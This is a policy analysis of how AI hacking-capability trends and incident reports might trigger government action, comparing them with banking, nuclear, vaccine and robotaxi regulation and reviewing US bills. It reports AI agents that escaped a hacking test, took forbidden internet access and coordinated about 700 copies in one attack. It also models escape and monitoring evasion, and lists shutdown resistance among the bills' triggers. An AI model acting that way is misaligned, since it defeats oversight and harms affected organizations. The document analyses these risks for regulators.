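Research automation could matter more than anything else on the list, because it changes how fast hacking horizons grow. Suppose that growth, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, sped up by the factor that METR estimated for Anthropic's models (1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8). Task length would then grow 29-fold in a year, or anywhere from 14-fold to about 140-fold across the range. This probably overstates the effect, since AISI's data already included some of the speed-up. The range is also too wide to be much use to officials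 for planning. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute because experts disagreed about what measurements of automated research imply, and better measurements alone may not settle that disagreement.

Planned compute would help least in forecasting how capable models will become. AISI's curve uses dates, not compute, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Training schedules would help predict when the next jump will come. For instance, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and a forecaster who knew this could have moved the expected date of the next jump.

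New data from public tests alone can change a forecast substantially. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved a prediction from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The prediction was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His reasons included a new version of METR's tests and scores for newly released models.

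### Officials who cited the trend

The clearest case is *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to British business leaders dated 15 April 2026. In it, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote that capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, and told firms to plan for rapid increases over the next year. AISI's own figure was 4.7 months. Ministers may have rounded it down or received a newer estimate, but the difference is significant, because doubling every four months implies eightfold growth in a year, compared with about sixfold at AISI's rate.

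The letter asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and follow advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the government recommends the same measures against ordinary attacks. The measures would also have made sense at a doubling time of eight months. The timing also suggests that the forecast did not trigger the letter. AISI had its new estimate in February, but the letter came eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

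Ofcom, the British communications regulator, went slightly further. In a letter of 21 April, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) cited a "rapidly accelerating trend" and told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models and act on them. Ofcom has legal powers over these companies and said it would check on their progress, but the letter relied on their existing security duties.

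The most concrete official step came from the United States, where CISA in June cut the deadline for federal agencies to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing AI threats, according to Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*. CISA also signed a joint statement in which the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected AI to transform cyber attack and defense within months. Neither step is publicly linked to a particular growth rate, so it is impossible to tell whether a slower trend would have led to a longer deadline.

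In December, the NCSC told organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also conceded that only the urgency of his advice was new.

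### Starting before the danger arrives

A forecast is more useful for a precaution that is expensive and slow. Suppose a government must replace old computer systems before AI can reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks, and the work takes 18 months. On the eight-month trend in the table, it must start by July 2027. The 4.7-month trend moves that deadline to March 2026, when measured horizons are still far below eight hours. The February revision could therefore have led officials to start at once instead of waiting more than a year, even though no model had crossed a threshold.

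Officials can decide when to start without being sure which trend is right. If each month of starting too early does 1 unit of harm and each month of starting too late does 3, starting 16 months too early does 16 units of harm and starting 16 months too late does 48. Officials should then start at once if they think the faster trend is more than 25% likely. A report that raised their estimate from 20% to 40% would change the decision. The forecast hardly matters for measures that do little harm if started early, such as installing updates promptly.

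Open model releases are the hardest deadline to plan for, because nobody can stop users from removing the models' safeguards. The AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. In July it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, which fits the NCSC's expectation that Astra-level capabilities will reach open models that year. Chinese companies developed both open models, and Britain has no frontier AI law that would make them disclose their release plans.

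## Reports that triggered action in banking, nuclear power, vaccines and robotaxis

British ministers cited a doubling time for AI hacking skills but did not commit to act if it reached a particular value. By contrast, since 1991 American law has required bank regulators to act by a deadline when a bank's capital falls below a set percentage. Nuclear regulators use a similar system for power plants. American officials had not fixed a number beforehand when they stopped a vaccine in 1999 and a robotaxi company in 2023, and in both cases they acted within a few weeks.

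### Banking: a number that closes a bank

A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the federal fund that insures them. Banks report their finances to regulators every quarter, and regulators use these figures to place each bank in one of five capital bands. The table shows the bands as of 2011, taken from *Bank Regulation* (2011) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The required responses come from the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

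| Band | Capital as a share of total assets (2011) | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | Nothing extra |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | Nothing extra |
| Undercapitalized | Under 4% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or the dismissal of directors; no bonuses for senior executives without approval |
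| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less | A receiver within 90 days, unless regulators justify something else |

The bands also use two ratios that weight assets by risk, and a bank drops a band if it fails any one of them. Regulators have since raised some of the thresholds.

A receiver takes over a failed bank and sells or winds it up. At the 2% line, regulators can take a different action only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees and they document why that action is better. The decision lapses after 90 days unless they make it again. If the bank is still below the line on average in the quarter that starts 270 days after it first crossed, they must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that meets several strict conditions and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable. When a failure costs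 the fund more than a set amount, the agency's inspector general must investigate how the agency supervised the bank.

The financial crisis was the first serious test of these rules, known as Prompt Corrective Action. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the bottom three bands. Of these, 270 failed and 46 closed with little or no loss to the fund. At the end of the period, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and the other 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without ever falling into those bands.

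The line predicted trouble very well. It caught 92% of the banks that failed, and only about 5% of those it flagged were healthy by the end. But all 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that never crossed the line. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that the rules had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

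The capital line was accurate largely because banks crossed it late. Capital falls only when a bank recognizes its losses, and bad loans build up before then. In early 2007, troubled loans made up 1.29% of assets at banks that would later fail, twice the 0.64% at healthy banks. A year later, the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%. Nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters in the bottom capital bands. A bank has 45 days to submit a plan and regulators generally have another 60 to decide on it, so more than half of two quarters could pass before regulators approved a plan.

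The losses show how wrong the reported figure could be. A bank that reports tangible equity of 2% should be able to repay everyone. If closing it costs the fund more than a quarter of its assets, its loans were worth far less than it reported, even allowing for the cost of a forced sale. Bank examiners regularly check the books, but they also have to estimate what a half-built housing development is worth.

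Regulators told GAO that the rules were not designed for so steep a decline. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, likewise found that regulators had applied the rules properly and that a framework based on capital has inherent limits. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. It had tested a model built on several such measures, which for early 2008 put the chance of failure within a year at about 20% for banks that went on to fail without crossing the capital line, and 3% for healthy ones. In the first section's example, a costly step made sense above 10%, so these estimates would have been useful to an official at the time. GAO ran the model after the crisis, but most of the model's measures came from research published in the 1990s.

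The rules had benefits that don't show up in the loss figures. Banks often hold more capital than required so that they stay above the threshold. Some state regulators under heavy local pressure to keep a bank open found it easier to close one when the law required it. The 90-day notice gave buyers time to examine a failing bank, and FDIC officials said buyers bid more as a result.

### Nuclear power: colors and columns

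The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded every operating reactor each quarter since 2000, using nearly two dozen performance indicators that plant owners submit and findings that its inspectors record. Each indicator or finding gets a color, from Green for very low safety significance through White and Yellow to Red.

One indicator counts scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of the reactor. The owner multiplies the number of unplanned scrams over the past four quarters by 7,000 and divides by the hours the reactor ran. A score above 3 turns the indicator from Green to White. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours and had three scrams scores 2.6 and stays Green. A fourth scram raises the score to 3.5, and the NRC carries out an extra inspection.

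The colors determine the plant's column in a table called the Action Matrix. The version below follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, the manual in force before the 2026 changes. A cornerstone is one of seven subjects, such as preventing radiation leaks to the public, that the NRC groups into three broader areas.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
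| 1 | Everything Green | Standard inspections |
| 2 | One or two Whites in an area | Checks the owner's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow, or three Whites in the same cornerstone or area | A broader inspection and usually a public meeting |
| 4 | One Red, several Yellows, or serious problems that persist or affect several cornerstones | An in-depth inspection and written commitments from the owner; may order a shutdown |
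| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does not allow the plant to operate |

The NRC can depart from the matrix, but its top staff official must approve each departure and tell the commissioners. A plant in column 4 stays there until it has met its written commitments, even if every color has returned to Green. The results are public, and *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, tracks the ratings for the 93 quarters from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023.

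Owners send in their indicators 21 days after the end of the quarter, and the NRC usually reviews them within five weeks of that date. An event in early January might therefore not change a plant's column until May. This delay does little harm because at least two NRC inspectors work at every plant and see most problems as they happen.

Inspectors' findings have probably become a more important reason for extra oversight than the indicators that plant owners report. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), by the NRC's top staff official, reports that the yearly average number of indicators worse than Green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, while the average for findings was about 70% lower. The paper doesn't count how often each source moved a plant to another column. If the two had been equally common before 2015, indicators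 would since have made up about a third of the results that can trigger a move, but the actual share depends on how common each was at the start.

Every indicator that left Green in those ten years involved a disturbance in the plant's operation, such as a scram (a rapid reactor shutdown). The indicators on radiation, emergency planning and security stayed Green at every plant, so they led to no extra inspections, though they may still have encouraged owners to keep their standards up.

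Inspectors also check the indicators, and King reports that they have found very few errors, hardly any of which would have changed a plant's column. NRC staff therefore proposed ending the separate check and moving its important parts into other inspections. But owners may report accurately because inspectors check, in which case the low error rate would be a reason to keep the check. The error rate can't show whether this is the case.

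The matrix is becoming more lenient. In January the commissioners decided that several White findings together will no longer put a plant in column 3 (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). White findings that a plant identifies itself will not count either, although inspectors will still follow them up. In March the commissioners voted for a smaller inspection program, which together with related changes cuts standard inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC plans to assess the combined effect by December 2028.

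Under the old rule, the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts was in column 4 from September 2015 until 2019 because of three White findings, with no Yellow or Red, according to a contribution to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) that defended the rule. The findings led inspectors to examine the plant's performance more closely. Under the new rule, a plant with that record would presumably stay in column 2. The change to self-identified findings is easier to justify, because a plant that can report a problem without a penalty has less reason to avoid finding it.

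### RotaShield: 15 reports and the expected number

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhea in infants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed it in August 1998. By 7 July 1999, a national reporting system run by the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. Anyone can file a report with this system, and officials can check reports against hospital records. X-rays or similar scans had confirmed all 15 cases.

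Some infants get intussusception without any vaccine, so the CDC had to estimate how many cases to expect by chance. Hospital records from New York gave a rate of about 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year before the vaccine existed. Doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses by 1 June. The number of cases expected in the week after a dose was therefore:

1,500,000 doses × (1/52) year × 51/100,000 per year ≈ 14.7

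Officials had reports of 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, fewer than chance alone would produce. A rule to suspend the vaccine once reports exceeded the expected number would have left it on the market.

That comparison is flawed because hospital records capture nearly every case, while a voluntary system captures only some. The table shows how likely 11 or more reports would be at different reporting rates if the vaccine were harmless.

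| Share of cases reported | Reports expected by chance | Probability of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14.7 | 87% |
| Half | 7.4 | 13% |
| A quarter | 3.7 | 0.1% |

The 11 reports would be alarming if doctors reported only a quarter of cases but unremarkable if they reported every case, and in July 1999 nobody knew the share. The timing of the illness was another clue, since 13 of the 15 infants became ill after the first of the three doses and 12 within a week of a dose. That could partly reflect reporting habits, because a doctor is more likely to suspect a vaccine given days earlier than one given months earlier. Early data from a Californian health plan and from Minnesota also suggested higher rates in vaccinated infants, but there were too few cases to be sure. In the trials before licensing, there had been five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600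 others. The difference could have been chance, but it was why officials were watching for this illness.

On 16 July the CDC recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until November, pending a larger study, although no rule required it to do so. Waiting did little harm because the rotavirus season was still months away in most of the United States. If the reports had arrived in December, postponement would have left many infants unprotected during the season, and the same evidence might not have justified it.

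The larger study compared infants who had had the illness with similar infants who had not, and found that the risk was more than 20 times higher from three days to two weeks after the first dose. This amounted to roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, and the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation the same month. The suspension had come nine days after the last of the 15 reports, and it took about three more months to get strong enough evidence for a permanent decision.

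### Cruise: a crash report without the dragging

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials from several agencies the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that its staff had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection and had relied on the video instead of describing what it showed. The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

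The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked Cruise for the complete footage, which arrived on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV's regulations already allowed it to suspend permits on these grounds, but did not require a suspension after any particular kind of crash.

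With the dragging left out, the crash looked like one that a careful human driver might not have avoided either. The dragging revealed a flaw in the software that every Cruise car ran. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled 950 cars in November.

Federal rules required a report within one day of a serious crash and an update after ten days, which are shorter deadlines than most of those for AI incidents. Cruise reported on time but left out the dragging. In September 2024, almost a year after the crash, it agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. In November it admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Both sums were small for a company on which General Motors had spent more than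 $10 billion. The suspension did far more damage, and it came because a second agency had evidence that the DMV lacked.

### Bank watch lists: 631 days of warning

Bank regulators also use models and quarterly reports to put banks that show early signs of trouble on watch lists. Supervisors then decide what to do about each bank, whereas the capital rules set a fixed response.

GAO reviewed 252 banks that failed between the start of 2008 and September 2010. More than 80% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. Regulators had the information early and the legal power to act on it, but many waited. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28% received no enforcement action outside the capital rules until their last 90 days, if at all, and half received none until their last 180 days. For later failures,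 these shares fell to about 8% and 22%, so regulators seem to have learned during the crisis.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards and concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases. In about half of the 72, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. The regulators preferred to work informally with banks. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices. Congress passed the capital rules later that year but left regulators more discretion over the other unsafe practices, and they seldom used those powers.

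The 2011 figures cover only banks that failed, so if quiet pressure saved other banks on the watch lists, the figures make the lists look less effective than they were. Even so, the lists show that early and accurate reports to an official with full authority can lead to very little. The first section's fifth test, a response fixed in advance, therefore matters more in practice than in theory.

| System | What officials received | Who could check it | Response fixed in advance | Time to action |
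|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rules | Quarterly capital ratios | Bank examiners | Yes, for each band | Up to 90 days at the 2% line |
| Nuclear Action Matrix | Owners' indicators; inspectors' findings | Inspectors based at the plant | Yes, mainly extra inspections | Up to four months for an indicator |
| RotaShield | 15 reports of an illness | Officials, using hospital records | No | 9 days after the last report |
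| Cruise | Crash reports and video | Agencies that had the full video | No, but the power existed | 11 days after the full video |
| Bank watch lists | Early signs of trouble | Bank examiners | No | Often over a year, or never |

### What frontier AI shares with these industries

Of these cases, Cruise is the most like frontier AI. An incident with an AI agent is a single event that leaves detailed records, so investigators can work out what happened. The three investigators of the Hugging Face breach had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents. As with Cruise's cars, many copies of a model run the same software, so one well-understood failure can justify action on all of them. Officials don't need to know how often the failure happens, and the DMV acted against Cruise without calculating how often its cars dragged pedestrians.

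This works only if the evidence is complete and someone outside the company can see it. OpenAI had lost some of the agents' early messages and had a say in what the investigators asked. No agency has its own copy of such records, whereas one did have a copy of Cruise's video. The DMV could also suspend Cruise's permit, but American AI developers don't need a permit, so officials had to use export controls instead to get Claude Fable 5 taken offline.

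### Missing base rates

The RotaShield calculation needed three numbers: how many doses doctors had given, how often the illness occurs without the vaccine, and what share of cases gets reported. Officials have none of the equivalent numbers for AI incidents.

Agent runs are the equivalent of vaccine doses, and a developer can count them exactly, whereas the CDC had to rely on an estimate of how many of the distributed doses doctors had used. Comparison rates are harder to find because agents have no equivalent of an unvaccinated group. An earlier model doing similar tasks is probably the best substitute, although a newer model usually gets harder tasks and more access. Human contractors are another option, but few companies record how often contractors go beyond their instructions.

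The number of runs also limits what anyone can learn before release, so a restricted release can catch common problems but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that the existing model causes an unauthorized intrusion once in 50 million runs and the new one does so twice as often. If trusted partners run the new model 100 million times, the expected number of incidents is two at the old rate and four at the new one. But four or more incidents would occur 14% of the time even at the old rate, so four would be weak evidence that the new model is worse. After a billion runs, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, and mistaking one rate for the other is very unlikely. Similarly, the five cases among 10,000 infants in the vaccine trials were too few to establish the risk that became clear after 1.5 million doses.

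If developers counted incidents the same way and monitored their agents equally well, officials could have usable incident rates much sooner than vaccine regulators do. It took nine months to give 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, while a large developer can carry out a billion agent runs in weeks or months.

### No long series and no agreed link to harm

The capital thresholds came after decades of bank failures, and the crisis provided 295 more to judge them by. The NRC has 25 years of data on a fleet of reactors that changes slowly. AI regulators have a few years of scores on tests that soon become too easy. A new model also takes the lead on Epoch AI's index about every seven weeks, so a quarterly indicator would give at most one or two readings on each leading model. A trend can therefore only cover a developer or the whole industry, as the AI Security Institute's curve does.

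In banking, the reported number is tied to harm almost by definition, because a bank with no capital can't repay everyone. The RotaShield reports counted the harm itself. But nobody has agreed how much more harm to expect from a model trained with twice the compute, or from one whose time horizon is 40 hours instead of 20. A trigger set at such a value might still be sensible, but officials would struggle to defend it against a developer who called it arbitrary.

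Nuclear power shows that a regulator can build this link without waiting for disasters. No American reactor has melted down since the NRC introduced its colors, but pumps, valves and power supplies fail often enough to measure. Engineers estimate these failure rates and combine them into a probability of damage to the reactor's core. For many findings, White means that a problem raised the yearly probability of core damage by between one in a million and one in 100,000. Yellow starts at one in 100,000 and Red at one in 10,000.

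Something similar is conceivable for AI agents. Suppose that one run in 10 million escapes its test environment, one escape in 20 reaches another organization's systems, monitoring misses one in five of those intrusions, and one in 100 unnoticed intrusions reaches something critical, such as a hospital network. A developer with a billion runs a quarter would then expect 100 escapes, five intrusions, one unnoticed intrusion and 0.01 critical ones per quarter, or one critical intrusion every 25 years. A regulator could then ask how much a given weakness raises that frequency. Switching off monitoring, for example, would raise it to once every five years.

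The calculation relies on each run failing independently, which reactor engineers can't assume even for pumps, since one flood can disable several at once. AI agents are even less likely to fail independently. Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, and in July about 700 of them joined a single attack after finding a way to communicate. A failure rate estimated from agents working alone would have made that attack look almost impossible.

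## Proposals to fix the government's response in advance

Bank regulators and nuclear inspectors have to respond when a reported number crosses a set threshold, but AI reporting rules rarely require officials to do anything. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules, lists four recurring measures, all of them duties for developers: safety frameworks, publication of those frameworks, risk assessment and risk mitigation. An official who receives an alarming report can investigate, ask for more information or do nothing.

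The main exception is the EU's compute threshold, which automatically brings heavier legal duties. But no compute figure, test result or incident obliges the Commission to restrict a model. In the United States, a model that exceeds the NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability qualifies for a review that its developer can decline.

Several proposals in Congress would let officials halt a dangerous model. None had become law by late November, according to Tam. President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

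### From company promises to a draft bill

AI companies committed to some of their own responses in advance before governments considered doing the same. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, described this kind of promise in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer commits to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and to delay the model if they aren't. People who disagree about whether a capability will ever arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

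In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes commercial sense, but the promise is now weakest when several companies are closely matched and most tempted to cut corners. A law that binds all of them avoids this problem, at least within one country.

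By June, Anthropic was asking for such a law. Two days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the company wanted the rules to address the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

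The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October is narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, so AI-accelerated research would no longer qualify. Failing to meet a safety standard, which was Amodei's test in June, would not be enough to block a model.

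### Who could halt a model, and when

The most detailed alternative to Anthropic's draft is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The same month, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Obernolte and Lieu had signed the June letter asking the Commerce Department to explain the Fable 5 order, according to Representative Sam Liccardo's office.

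| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Present or impending risk on the same scale | An incident that has already happened |
| Causes or incidents covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; escape from control | Resisting shutdown; hiding from monitoring; loss of control; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million |
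| Who decides | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA |
| How long an order lasts | Not public | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed limit |
| When a court gets involved | Before the halt | After a final order | After the order |

None of the three proposals obliges officials to halt anything. In Karnofsky's terms, both House bills have a fairly precise "if" but no "then", because they use the word "may" for the power to suspend. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could choose not to go to court. A Secretary who concluded that a model was about to cause a catastrophe could lawfully leave it on sale.

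The FRONTIER Act does fix two other steps. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors, and an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Anthropic's draft has a similar 72-hour rule for outside evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, each emergency order would have to list the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met them. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 in June, it gave no criteria for restoring them.

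The bills differ most on whether officials can act before anyone reviews their reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order before completing the required finding, and without warning if there is no time to give it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the case. No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, unless the developer raises a constitutional claim. An 18-day suspension like Fable 5's could therefore begin and end without court review.

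Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge in Washington before it could halt a model, and no other agency could halt one, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Judges can rule on urgent requests within a day or so, but they would have to weigh technical evidence that officials had barely had time to check. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

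The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This may not prevent another order like June's, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter on Fable 5 cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, which might not count as a catastrophic risk.

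Either bill would replace some of the state laws that now produce most of the reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the FRONTIER Act's ban on similar state rules.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. The September draft would have let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test developers' products and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators were also discussing a role for courts in blocking releases. Newsquawk, a headline service, later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold.

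Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the proposal closest to a fully fixed response, a bill to permanently ban companies from developing "superintelligence". Their summary defines this partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials would have no discretion about the response, so companies would argue about the definition, for which there is no agreed test.

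### The 2026 events under each trigger

The table applies the triggers to five events from 2026, as if each rule had already been in force. The legal judgments are rough because no court or agency has interpreted any of this wording.

| Trigger and response | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft: a judge can halt the model | Unlikely | No, on Anthropic's account | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
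| FRONTIER Act: Commerce can suspend the model | Possibly | Disputed | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| AI Kill Switch Act: Homeland Security can order a shutdown | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| FRONTIER Act: the developer must report within 72 hours | Possibly, for an early version | No | Yes | Probably | No known incident |
| NSA's classified threshold: voluntary review | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

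**Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.** The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be a year away. A Secretary could have argued that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would create a material risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's release to selected partners and for Astra with its safeguards on. The bill also allows an order that restricts a model only while particular safeguards are missing, so the Secretary could have required the limits that OpenAI placed on Astra voluntarily.

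**Fable 5.** Anthropic's defense was that other models could do the same things. The FRONTIER Act is unclear on whether that would matter. It counts a model's help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which seems to support Anthropic, since GPT-5.5 was on sale. But the bill's separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a government lawyer could argue that other models' abilities are irrelevant. Congress should settle this before passing the bill, because what other models could do was the main factual dispute in June.

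The Kill Switch Act may not cover the Hugging Face attack, although the attack seems to fit its description of models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. The Act excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. It also covers only companies that sell access to their technology, and most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI never sold. The text on Rep. Ted Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it could not have been written with the attack in mind. Lieu now cites such hacks as a reason to pass the bill (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). CISA could narrow these gaps, because it would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan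 bill*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule suits the breaches much better. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody. The deadline runs from when the developer learns facts that justify a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, so a report could have been due about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Commerce Department would have had to read the report but not act on it.

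**The classified threshold.** Outsiders can't fill in the last row, because the NSA keeps both the benchmark and the threshold secret. An administration official told Axios in June that Mythos had set the bar for a national security threat, so the three models that officials worried about might well have exceeded the threshold. If they had, the only consequence would have been a voluntary review.

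No proposal would clearly have halted a model in any of the five cases. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading AI companies had disclosed by early November caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticizes Anthropic's conditions as too narrow. Someone who thinks the Fable 5 order was an overreaction could see the lack of clear halts as a sign that the triggers are about right.

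### The case for deciding in advance

Speed is the most obvious argument for fixing the response in advance, although officials took Fable 5 offline within about a day without any rule. A fixed response would help more when officials know about a problem but keep postponing a decision, as regulators often did with banks on their watch lists.

For AI, predictability is currently a better argument for fixing the response in advance. A developer that knew the threshold could test a model against it before planning a launch, and customers could arrange a backup. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, as saying after the Fable 5 order that "things feel very ad hoc". The Institute for Law & AI called the order a "de facto licensing regime" and an urgent reason for federal legislation.

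Lobbying is hardest to resist after a bad result, when the company knows exactly how much it stands to lose and the people who would be harmed don't know who they are. Setting a threshold beforehand moves the lobbying to the drafting stage, where companies are also active. Anthropic, for example, has written a bill that would apply to itself and has reportedly held up the Senate's. But early lobbying does less damage because nobody knows yet whose model will cross the threshold.

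Fixing the government's response in advance could also make reporting more accurate. A developer that can't predict how officials will react has a reason to disclose as little as possible. If it knew that officials would act only above a published threshold, it could report results well below that threshold without fear. But it would lose a lot by reporting results above the threshold, so the law would need serious penalties for hiding them.

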